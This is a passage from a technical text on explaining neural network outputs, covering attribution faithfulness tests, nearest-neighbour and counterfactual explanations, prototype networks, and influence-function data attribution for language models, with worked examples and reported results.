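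One such rule, in a method called AttnLRP, splits relevance equally between two multiplied quantities. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a problem with this rule using the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the inputs 2, 3 and 4 get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. The relevances differ even though the function is the same, so Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to the original rules applies to this one too.

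You et al. also compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older method that treats attention weights as constants. On BERT, a language model from 2018, CP-LRP better matched the effects of removing tokens, although AttnLRP had done better in earlier deletion and insertion tests. Removal is also an imperfect standard because, as with occlusion, the effects of removing tokens separately can add up to more than the score.

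### Tests with natural text

Removing words can also produce text unlike what the model normally reads. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this happens. They called a changed text unnatural if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned Gemma-2b and film reviews, replacing important words with a placeholder for unknown words made at least 97% of the texts unnatural for each of three attribution methods. Deleting the words instead made 20% to 81% of them unnatural.

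Their test uses a second language model, the editor, to write natural replacements. An attribution method ranks words by their importance to a classification, such as "positive". The editor rewrites the top 10% of words, trying to change the result to the second most likely class. If this fails, it rewrites 20%, and so on up to 50%. A good attribution should let the editor succeed with fewer changes. Between 1% and 11% of the editors' texts were unnatural.

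The table shows the average share of words that one of the editors rewrote in film reviews. Lower values are better. The fine-tuned model had extra training on this task.

| Attribution method | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Word removal | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| Random ranking | 44.6% | 44.8% |

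For the instruction-tuned model, which better reflects how people use language models, every method scored within about four percentage points of a random ranking. On news articles, no method consistently beat random. The result for Integrated Gradients may be too pessimistic, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only 5 points along the path, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. The test also depends on the editor, which may be able to change the model's output even when the highlighted words are unimportant.

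Some tests for comparing attribution methods have another flaw. They keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution, so a method with higher scores can look better simply because more text remains. If one method gives ten words 0.9 each and another gives them 0.3 each, the test keeps nine words on average for the first and three for the second. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) correct this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes the expected number of words kept equal across methods. Their own gradient method then did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

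### Features inside a language model

Attribution can also score features inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each number stands for something a person can recognise, such as praise. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) tested whether SHAP finds the inner features that matter when GPT-2 Small processes film reviews.

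They trained two small classifiers to predict from these features whether a review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the classifiers. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful". The sizes of the SHAP values and the effects correlated modestly, at 0.256 for a linear classifier and 0.279 for a small neural network. The signs of the SHAP values did not reliably show whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful", with correlations of −0.054 and −0.157, neither statistically significant. For the neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed much better with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80, than with the measured effects.

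Part of the mismatch may come from the experiment's design, because SHAP explained the classifiers but the interventions changed GPT-2, which may use the features differently. The linear classifier's own coefficients predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.410. The experiment also covers only one layer of a small model from 2019.

A second experiment used pairs of sentences. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the inner features that had changed from the others fairly well, scoring 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only opinion word, SHAP scored 0.52, so an explanation of the shortened sentence alone gave almost no sign of what was missing. This is a serious gap for an O-contrast, where the outputs may differ because one case lacks something the other has.

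### Paraphrases that get different answers

A language model can give different answers to two prompts that mean the same thing. Xie and Al-Moubayed's pairs are only indirect evidence about this, because their edits deliberately changed the meaning. A model that picks tokens at random can also answer the same prompt differently on two runs, so the first step is to compare the probabilities of both answers under both prompts, which avoids mistaking chance for an effect of wording.

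If the paraphrases differ by a few interchangeable words, a table of hybrids can show which ones matter. Suppose a model answers "No" to "May I mix these pills?" and "Yes" to "May I combine these tablets?". The margins below, the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No", are again invented:

| | "pills" | "tablets" |
|---|---|---|
| "mix" | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| "combine" | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Changing "mix" to "combine" reverses the answer by itself, but changing "pills" to "tablets" does not. The Shapley values are 0.85 for the verb and 0.15 for the noun, which add up to the full difference of 1. But the table doesn't show why the network treats the two verbs differently.

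Many paraphrases also change the word order, so their tokens don't line up and the hybrids may be ungrammatical. Documents supplied with both questions are easier to compare, because they are the same features in each prompt. A user can apply ContextCite to the same answer, such as "Yes", under both wordings. If one document strongly raises the answer's probability under the first wording but not the second, the wording has changed how the model uses that document.

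## Explaining an output by its nearest examples

The simplest example-based explanations show the training examples that the network treats as most similar to the input, rather than scoring the input's parts. For example, a doctor who doubts a classifier's reading of a scan could look at the ten training scans closest to that scan, along with their diagnoses.

### Retrieval step by step

Retrieval compares embeddings, in four steps:

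1. Choose a layer of the trained network.
2. Run every known case through the network and store its embedding at that layer, along with its label (the answer recorded in the training data) and the network's own output.
3. Choose a distance, a rule for measuring how far apart two embeddings are.
4. Run the new case, called the query, and return the k stored cases with the closest embeddings, along with their labels and outputs.

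The choice of distance can reverse the explanation. Suppose a lender's network has an inner layer of only two numbers and refuses an applicant whose embedding is (0, 0). The store holds two cases, P and Q:

| Stored case | Embedding | Output | Distance from the query | Distance after dividing the second number by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | Approved | 1 | 1 |
| Q | (0, 2) | Refused | 2 | 0.5 |

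P is nearest by straight-line distance, so the user sees an approved applicant as the explanation of a refusal. *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), calls this kind of mismatch confusing. If the software first divides the second number by 4, perhaps because that number varies more across the data, Q is nearest and the refusal looks well supported, even though the network is the same.

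Another common choice is cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two embeddings. It puts (1, 1) and (3, 3) at distance zero, even though later layers may produce different outputs for them.

The nearest examples also depend on the layer where distance is measured. Distances between raw inputs describe the data rather than the network, so recent methods tend to use an inner layer. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) retrieved ten neighbours for a picture of a blue car at various layers. In the early layers, many of the neighbours shared its blue and white colours. In the middle layers, they were cars with a similar front. In the deepest layers, some looked quite unlike the query but still had wheels and the general form of a land vehicle.

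### Neighbours fetched after the fact

In most uses, the network produces its output as usual, and software then looks for the nearest training examples. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, did this for a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a widely used classifier labelled "basketball". Of the ten nearest training photographs of basketball, seven showed Black players and three white players, and the ball was often in the air, as it was in the Obama photograph. When they cropped out the football, the output changed to "racket", and the nearest photographs of that class showed white tennis players on grass. Earlier researchers had used the photograph as evidence of racial bias, and Papernot and McDaniel suggested that the ball had also contributed to the "basketball" label.

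The neighbours are weak evidence for this because the network did not use them to produce the output. The search covered only the class that the network had already chosen, so it would have returned basketball players whatever the reason for the output. The crop is better evidence because changing the input changed the output, although the crop may also have removed some of the background.

### Neighbours that make the prediction

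Papernot and McDaniel's main proposal, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, uses the labels of the nearest training examples to choose the output. It finds the 75 training examples nearest to the input at each layer. For each possible class, it counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. It compares this count with the counts that held-out labelled cases get for their correct labels. A class's support is the share of held-out cases whose count is at least as high, and the output is the class with the most support.

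Suppose there are two layers with three neighbours at each, labelled cat, cat, dog at the first layer and cat, cat, cat at the second. The count of neighbours with a different label is 1 for "cat" and 5 for "dog". If 60 of 100 held-out cases have a count of at least 1, and 5 have a count of at least 5, the support is 0.60 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", so the output is "cat".

If even the winning class has little support, the training data contains few similar cases. Papernot and McDaniel gave a digit classifier pictures of letters, so any answer would be wrong. The average support for the classifier's answers was 6%, while the original network gave its own answers an average probability of 33%.

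Lee, Clarke and colleagues, in *Improving Trust in Deep Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, use a simpler vote among the three nearest examples at the last hidden layer. Their network judges from a photograph whether a drone is pointing left, right or straight along a forest trail. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied Deep k-Nearest Neighbors to text. Accuracy barely changed in any of these experiments:

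| Task | Original network | Neighbours decide | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 99.1% | Papernot and McDaniel |
| House numbers | 90.6% | 90.9% | Papernot and McDaniel |
| Traffic signs | 93.4% | 93.6% | Papernot and McDaniel |
| Direction of a forest trail | 89.1% | 89.8% | Lee and colleagues |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 81.2% | 81.0% | Wallace and colleagues |

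Dong and colleagues' method, EBE-DNN, takes a vote among the k nearest neighbours at one layer, counting each equally. They tried all 20 convolutional layers of a network on three standard image collections. On handwritten digits, the vote was more accurate than the original network at every layer except the topmost. On pictures of clothing, the middle layers did best. On small pictures of animals and vehicles, the vote was about as accurate as the network at layers 16 and 19 but much less accurate at layer 15. The choice of layer mattered far more than the number of neighbours, and ten neighbours were enough for a good result. Dong and colleagues compared the layers on the test images, so the best layer's result may slightly overstate its accuracy.

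### What the vote explains

When a vote among retrieved neighbours determines the output, showing the user those neighbours and the voting rule faithfully explains the last step. Neighbours retrieved after the output is produced are not guaranteed to be a faithful explanation, because the network would have given the same output without them.

The guarantee covers the voting classifier but not the network it replaces. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of cases. They are especially likely to disagree near the boundary between two outputs, where near-identical cases with different outputs tend to lie. A lender that uses the original network to make decisions and the vote only to explain them is again retrieving neighbours after the decision has been made.

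The vote also leaves the embedding unexplained. Lee and colleagues found a forest path whose neighbours were rock walls of similar colour and texture, although a drone should fly along a path and turn away from a wall. In another case, the network treated a tree's shadow on the ground like a tree's silhouette against the sky. The user can see that the network represents these images similarly, but not why. Nor are the neighbours the only training examples that matter, because the whole training set shaped the embedding. (Measuring how much each example mattered requires its influence, which is different from its similarity.)

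Agreement among the neighbours is only a rough guide to whether the output is right. In Lee and colleagues' test, all three neighbours agreed for 92% of the correct outputs but also for 49% of the wrong ones. A unanimous vote was right 94% of the time, compared with 90% for all votes. The neighbours were more useful for finding a mistake in the experiment. In an early version, the network's near-perfect accuracy was misleading because almost every test photograph had a nearly identical neighbour in the training set, taken from the same stretch of video.

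Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that neighbours alone explain little when each case has hundreds of features. They also search for the smallest change to the input that would alter the neighbours' vote. In their example, a classifier labels a handwritten digit "4" because its nearest neighbour is a 4. Changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels brings it closer to a 9, and those pixels show which parts of the shape mattered. This classifier compares pixels directly. If the neighbours were found in a network's embedding instead, the search would also have to run through the network.

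### Why a contrast needs an unlike neighbour

Neighbours with the same output as the query, called like neighbours, do little to explain an O-contrast. If a lender approves A and refuses B, a list of approved applicants who resemble A shows that A's approval was typical, but not why B was refused. Those applicants may resemble B just as closely.

A vote among the nearest examples can partly explain why two similar inputs get different outputs. Suppose two almost identical scans each have three neighbours. They share one healthy neighbour and one diseased one, but the third is healthy for the first scan and diseased for the second. The third neighbour explains the whole difference between the votes, but not why such a small difference between the scans changed which neighbour came third.

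Comparing neighbours layer by layer can show where a network starts to treat two inputs differently. For adversarial examples, Papernot and McDaniel found that neighbours in the early layers often still had the original image's class, and that the wrong class gradually became dominant in later layers. Their method also counts neighbours from the early layers, so it often recovered the correct class. On traffic signs altered by one attack, it raised accuracy from 3.0% to 74.5%. Against another attack, accuracy rose only from 6.5% to 13.6%.

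The nearest unlike neighbour addresses the contrast more directly. If h(x) is the network's output for x, and d is the distance, the nearest unlike neighbour is the stored case x′ that minimises

d(x, x′), subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses this definition, but some methods compare the stored case's label with the query's output instead. This can fail when the network's output for the stored case differs from its label. For example, if the records list a person as refused but the current network would approve them, that person doesn't provide a contrast to an approved applicant. *NICE* (2021) avoids this problem by using only stored cases whose label matches the network's output.

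An unlike neighbour may still differ from the query in many irrelevant ways. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) counts a pair as good only if its members differ in at most two features. In sparse data, it is hard to find a case that forms a good pair with the query, so the method finds a good pair that includes a case similar to the query and applies the difference between its members to the query.

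NICE instead removes the irrelevant differences. It copies the unlike neighbour's values into the query one feature at a time, keeping the most promising hybrid at each step, until the output changes. Suppose A is the nearest unlike neighbour of both B and C. NICE copies only A's savings for C, who lacked nothing else, and copies both features for B.

This is a quick way to search a table of hybrids. With ten differing features, NICE needs to test at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 of the 1,024 hybrids, but it may miss a smaller set of features that works only in combination. *DisCERN* (2021) uses feature attributions to choose which values to copy, so errors in the attributions can affect its result. If the user has named a case for comparison, such as a neighbour who got the loan, the same method can copy values from that case instead of from the nearest one the software finds.

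### Searching for the smallest change

Counterfactual explanations need not start from a stored case at all. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 and would have approved on £45,000. They find such statements by searching for a changed input x′ that solves

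min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the score and y′ is the score the applicant wants. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises moving far from the original input. The software raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to y′.

To measure distance, they recommend dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much the feature typically varies between people, and then adding up the results. Explanations found with this distance tend to change only a few features.

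A counterfactual explanation gives B the information that Shapley values could not. The original lender requires both just over half a year in the job and just over half a month of savings, while the second lender accepts either one.

The result still depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With an unscaled distance, the nearest inputs that gave an average prediction were a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible, and an exam score of 20.6. After they scaled each feature by its spread in the data, the nearest inputs were a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

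With images, the same search produces adversarial examples, which seem to lie just outside the range of real images. Wachter and colleagues therefore consider whether a counterfactual is a possible case at least as important as how close it is.

For complex data such as photographs, Poché and colleagues describe a choice between real counterfactuals, which are plausible, and generated ones, which are closer to the original and change less of it but use one model to explain another. *GLANCE* (2024) tests a compromise that samples points on the line from a refused applicant to an approved one and returns any that the model approves. On the line from B at (0, 0) to A at (1, 3), the original lender approves every point beyond halfway, (0.5, 1.5). These points are closer to B than A is, but may not resemble any real applicant.

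### Many correct answers

The second lender would approve B if B had slightly more time in the job or slightly more savings, and neither answer is more correct. The number of possible counterfactuals grows quickly with the number of features. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows ten algorithms giving widely different counterfactuals for the same case. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) lists what users may want from a counterfactual, including a small total change, few changed features, realistic values and changes a person can make, though these aims can conflict.

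A lender can exploit this freedom. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a refused woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Any of these changed applications would succeed:

| Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
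| €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

A lender that prefers the fewest changes should report the first row, which shows that gender matters. To hide this, it can claim afterwards that it prefers the smallest scaled distance, and report the third row instead. Both rules are reasonable, so the applicant has no reason to suspect the switch.

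An auditor may not notice either. Hinns and colleagues tested a popular counterfactual generator on a standard dataset for predicting income. When they banned changes to sensitive features such as sex and marital status, the explanations changed fewer features on average in 25 of 100 comparisons, because the generator stops at the first answer it finds. In another test, an auditor who had the full code and knew the stated rule found nothing wrong in the first ten explanations, and only 8 of the first 100 broke the rule. Wachter and colleagues had already warned that although a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that race affected the decision, one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect.

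Having several explanations for one output can be useful. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) points out that different explanations can suit different users and purposes. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, since a single one might involve something they can't change. Leofante and Potyka (2024), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, show that reporting several can also make explanations more robust, but the number needed for a guarantee can be impractically large, so they select a smaller, varied set.

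In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) consider standard counterfactual explanations poorly suited to finding errors in the data or the computation, though people may need to find such errors to challenge a decision. They propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. This proposal also suits an O-contrast. A refused applicant could enter a neighbour's savings and see whether the refusal stands, rather than relying on a comparison the lender chose.

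### Prototype networks

A prototype network builds comparison with examples into the classifier, but compares parts of images instead of whole cases. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2018). ProtoPNet turns a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of embeddings (*Human-aligned Deep Learning*, 2025). During training, it learns prototypes, which are embeddings of typical parts, such as a bird's wing. It then matches each prototype to the nearest patch of a training image to show users what the prototype represents.

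To classify a photograph, ProtoPNet measures the distance from each prototype to every cell of the grid and converts closeness into a similarity score. A class's score is a weighted sum of these similarities. Chen and Li's team report accuracy comparable to that of an ordinary network of the same type.

Because the last step is a sum, the difference between two photographs' scores divides exactly among the prototypes. Suppose a wing prototype and a beak prototype both have a weight of 1. If the wing similarity is 4 in the first photograph and 1 in the second, the wing contributes 3 to the difference. If the beak similarities are 2 and 3, the beak contributes −1, so the total difference is 2. This breakdown answers an O-contrast about the scores without a separate attribution method, but it doesn't explain why the similarities differ.

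A person may also see no similarity between two patches that the network matches, or may see a different similarity from the one the network used. If both patches are red and round, a viewer may assume that colour matters when the network is using shape. Lee and colleagues' example of paths and rock walls shows the same problem with whole images. The displayed patch can also mislead because it shows only the square of 32 by 32 pixels that corresponds to a grid cell, while the cell's embedding can depend on pixels well outside that square.

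*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tests which properties matter by changing the hue, shape or another property of the image and measuring how far the similarity score falls. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) instead show several training patches for each prototype. They report comparable accuracy with this change. If the patches share only a shade of blue, the viewer can infer that colour is what matters. Several patches help to rule out traits that only some of them share, but if all of them are both blue and striped, the viewer still has to guess which trait matters, whereas changing the hue tests that guess directly.

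### When the examples are people

Showing a refused loan applicant the nearest approved applicant reveals a real person's finances and loan decision. Removing the name may not be enough, because a colleague could recognise the person from their age, job and income. Someone who can submit invented applications could also collect many people's records by varying the details in each application.

Generated counterfactuals reduce this risk but don't always remove it. NICE copies values from a real person, so C would learn exactly how much A had saved. A point partway along the line between two applicants reveals less. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns of a risk to the lender too, because counterfactuals can leak enough information for users to copy or game a secret model.

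A classifier that relies on a vote must also keep data about its training cases for as long as it is in use. If the operator deletes one person's record, perhaps at that person's request, a similar person may get a different output.

Rounding the values protects people's privacy but can hide the reason for a decision. If a lender rounds time in the job to the nearest half-year, applicants with 0.51 and 0.49 years both appear as 0.5, which hides the only difference between them.

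## Tracing an output to influential training data

The training example that looks most similar to an input may have had little influence on the output. Similarity is measured by comparing two embeddings in the trained network, whereas influence is how much the output would change if the network were retrained with a training example removed or given more weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) illustrates the difference with a classifier of dogs and fish. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a photograph of a fish were photographs of dogs, which the network represented very differently from the fish.

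Influence can also expose a fault in the data. Koh and Liang took the records of 20,000 diabetic patients and deleted 20 of the 24 children under ten, leaving four, of whom three had soon returned to hospital. They then trained a simple model to predict which patients would return, and it misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The fault was not obvious from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one that marked children.

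### From a training example to an output

Training looks for the parameters θ, the constants in the network's arithmetic, that give the lowest average loss over n examples. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the network fits example z. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples' losses cancel out. (These gradients are taken with respect to the parameters, not the features of an input.)

Now give one example a little extra weight, ε, so that training minimises

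average loss + ε × L(z, θ)

The extra term pulls the parameters towards a better fit to z, and the rest of the data resists. The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes this resistance. It contains the second derivatives of the average loss, which show how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At the new minimum the pull and the resistance balance. Keeping only terms proportional to ε gives

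H × (shift in θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0, so the shift in θ is −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The last step carries the shift to the output. If f(x, θ) is the score for input x, then

change in f(x, θ) when z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x, θ) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

This is the influence function, which statisticians used for decades before Koh and Liang applied it to deep networks. Researchers often use the loss on a test case instead of the score.

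A simple example is a model that predicts the same number θ for everyone. Its training labels are 0, 0 and 3, and the loss is half the squared error, so the best θ is the mean, 1. The loss gradient for the label 3 is 1 − 3 = −2, and H is 1. Removing the 3 should therefore change the prediction by about (1/3) × (−2) = −0.67. The actual change is −1, because the mean of the two remaining labels is 0.

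The estimate understates the size of the change because it uses the H of all three examples. Removing the 3 lowers H from 1 to 2/3, and dividing −0.67 by 2/3 gives the correct −1. For a mean, the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with a thousand labels the gap would be only 0.1%. Deep networks have larger errors from other causes.

Removing either 0 has an estimated effect of +0.33, so the three estimates add up to zero. The estimates add up to zero for any model at an exact minimum, because the loss gradients cancel out there. Influences therefore don't divide a score among training examples the way complete attributions divide it among features, and they can't support a claim that one example accounts for a fifth of an output.

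### Approximations for large networks

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided building it with a procedure that needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Developers also usually stop training before the network reaches an exact minimum, and the Hessian may then have no inverse. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal. Damping also holds the parameters closer to their current values than retraining would.

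Language models need further shortcuts. The simplest is to ignore H and multiply the gradient for the training example by the gradient for the output. TracIn does this at several checkpoints saved during training and adds up the products. Without H, the estimate doesn't account for the resistance of the other examples. When Koh and Liang left out H for a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, every training 7 appeared to help with a test 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt. In fact, many of the harmful images were 7s.

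Storing the gradients is also difficult, because each has as many numbers as the network has parameters. TRAK and TrackStar make the gradients much shorter by random projection, which multiplies them all by the same random matrix. Products of the shortened gradients approximate products of the full ones, with some noise. K-FAC keeps more of the curvature by treating each layer separately and approximating its part of H with two much smaller matrices, but it ignores interactions between layers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied a refined version, EK-FAC, to large language models.

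Trajectory methods trace how leaving out an example at one training step affects all the later steps. They don't assume that training reached a minimum, but they need a record of the training run, and small errors can build up.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

The direct test of an influence estimate is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the actual change with the estimate. Koh and Liang did this for a digit classifier with only 2,616 parameters and found a correlation of 0.86. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found much lower correlations in larger networks. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.87 for the smallest network, 0.51 for one with 44,000 parameters and 0.22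 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network.

The results also depended on details of training. Without weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.35. Even with weight decay, the correlation for one small network ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. On a collection of 1.2 million photographs it was below 0.15, but the retraining there was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network a little longer without removing any images, the loss on one test photograph fell by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of a single training image.

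Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the smallest of these experiments 50 times and found no significant effect of a network's depth or width. They also saw the correlation between estimated and true changes fall sharply for larger networks, but attributed this to the test. In one comparison, two sets of estimates both had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true changes, although only one set matched them closely. During retraining, the loss on a test digit fluctuated instead of settling, a sign that the network had left the minimum that the formula describes. They conclude that such tests can't show that influence estimates are wrong. However, they computed influence only for the last layer, so their results don't show that the estimates are right for whole networks.

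Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offer a better explanation of the mismatch. They split it into five parts:

1. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from continued training.
2. Damping holds the parameters near their current values.
3. If the original training stopped early, further training changes the network even with nothing removed.
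4. The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
5. Software inverts H only approximately.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch in every task Bae and colleagues tried. They regard these as differences in what is being estimated rather than errors in the estimate. They argue that the formula estimates how the existing network would change if it were made to fit one example less well while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they are now. They computed this change directly for random examples, removed one at a time, and compared it with the influence estimates. The table shows rank correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits.

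| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | Bae and colleagues' alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only about 20 removals per network, the individual figures are rough, but the pattern is clear. Bae and colleagues consider the alternative question good enough for finding mislabelled examples. It is less useful to a refused applicant who asks whether the lender would have approved the loan without a certain record in the training data, because that question is about retraining from scratch, where the correlations were close to zero.

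### Tests on language models

Nobody can retrain a large language model once for every document, so researchers test influence estimates by removing whole groups of documents or planting facts whose source they know. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They then removed every sentence they could find with a certain property and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which suggests that the removed sentences had taught the first model the property. They then checked whether influence estimates ranked the removed sentences near the top of a sample of about five million.

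Each test compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one. Each training sentence's score was its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect version. The table shows how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property, under the best of three methods.

| Property | Example of a correct and an incorrect sentence | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
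| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
| Facts, general text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% |
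| Facts, Wikipedia | The same | 26% |

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "himself". For facts, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia named only one of the two things involved, and 19% named both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while plain gradient products were weakest throughout. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

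In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) measured how well attribution methods find the training documents that state a fact, changing one property of the training data at a time. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, then asked about them in wording absent from the training documents. If N documents stated a fact, recall was the share of them that a method ranked in its top N. When N rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the question reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. Changing the number of facts had less effect.

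Low recall isn't always a mistake, because removing one of 50 documents that state the same fact may change nothing. But Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the usual calculation. Only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, and averaging over all its tokens drowns them out. The standard loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability p, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p/(1 − p))

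At p = 0.99, the factor of 1 − p shrinks the gradient to 1% of its size, so a token that the model has learned well hardly counts. Yu and colleagues dropped this factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and distracting text, these two changes raised the recall of simple gradient products from 0.01 to 1.00.

A retraining test on an existing benchmark gives stronger evidence because it measures the effect of removing documents, not just whether they state the fact. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced accuracy by 8% with the standard loss and by 40% with the new one.

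The largest avoidable error in trajectory methods comes from assuming the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's change. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for AdamW and tests it by repeating training runs with one example left out of one step. The table shows rank correlations between the estimated and true effects at the highest and lowest learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

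| Network | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The new formula was better everywhere, but large steps still made its estimates inaccurate. The estimates were more accurate towards the end of training, when fewer steps remained for errors to build up. An influence list may therefore be more reliable for documents the model saw late than for those it saw early. The test is narrow because it keeps everything else in the training run the same.

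### Influence and plain text search

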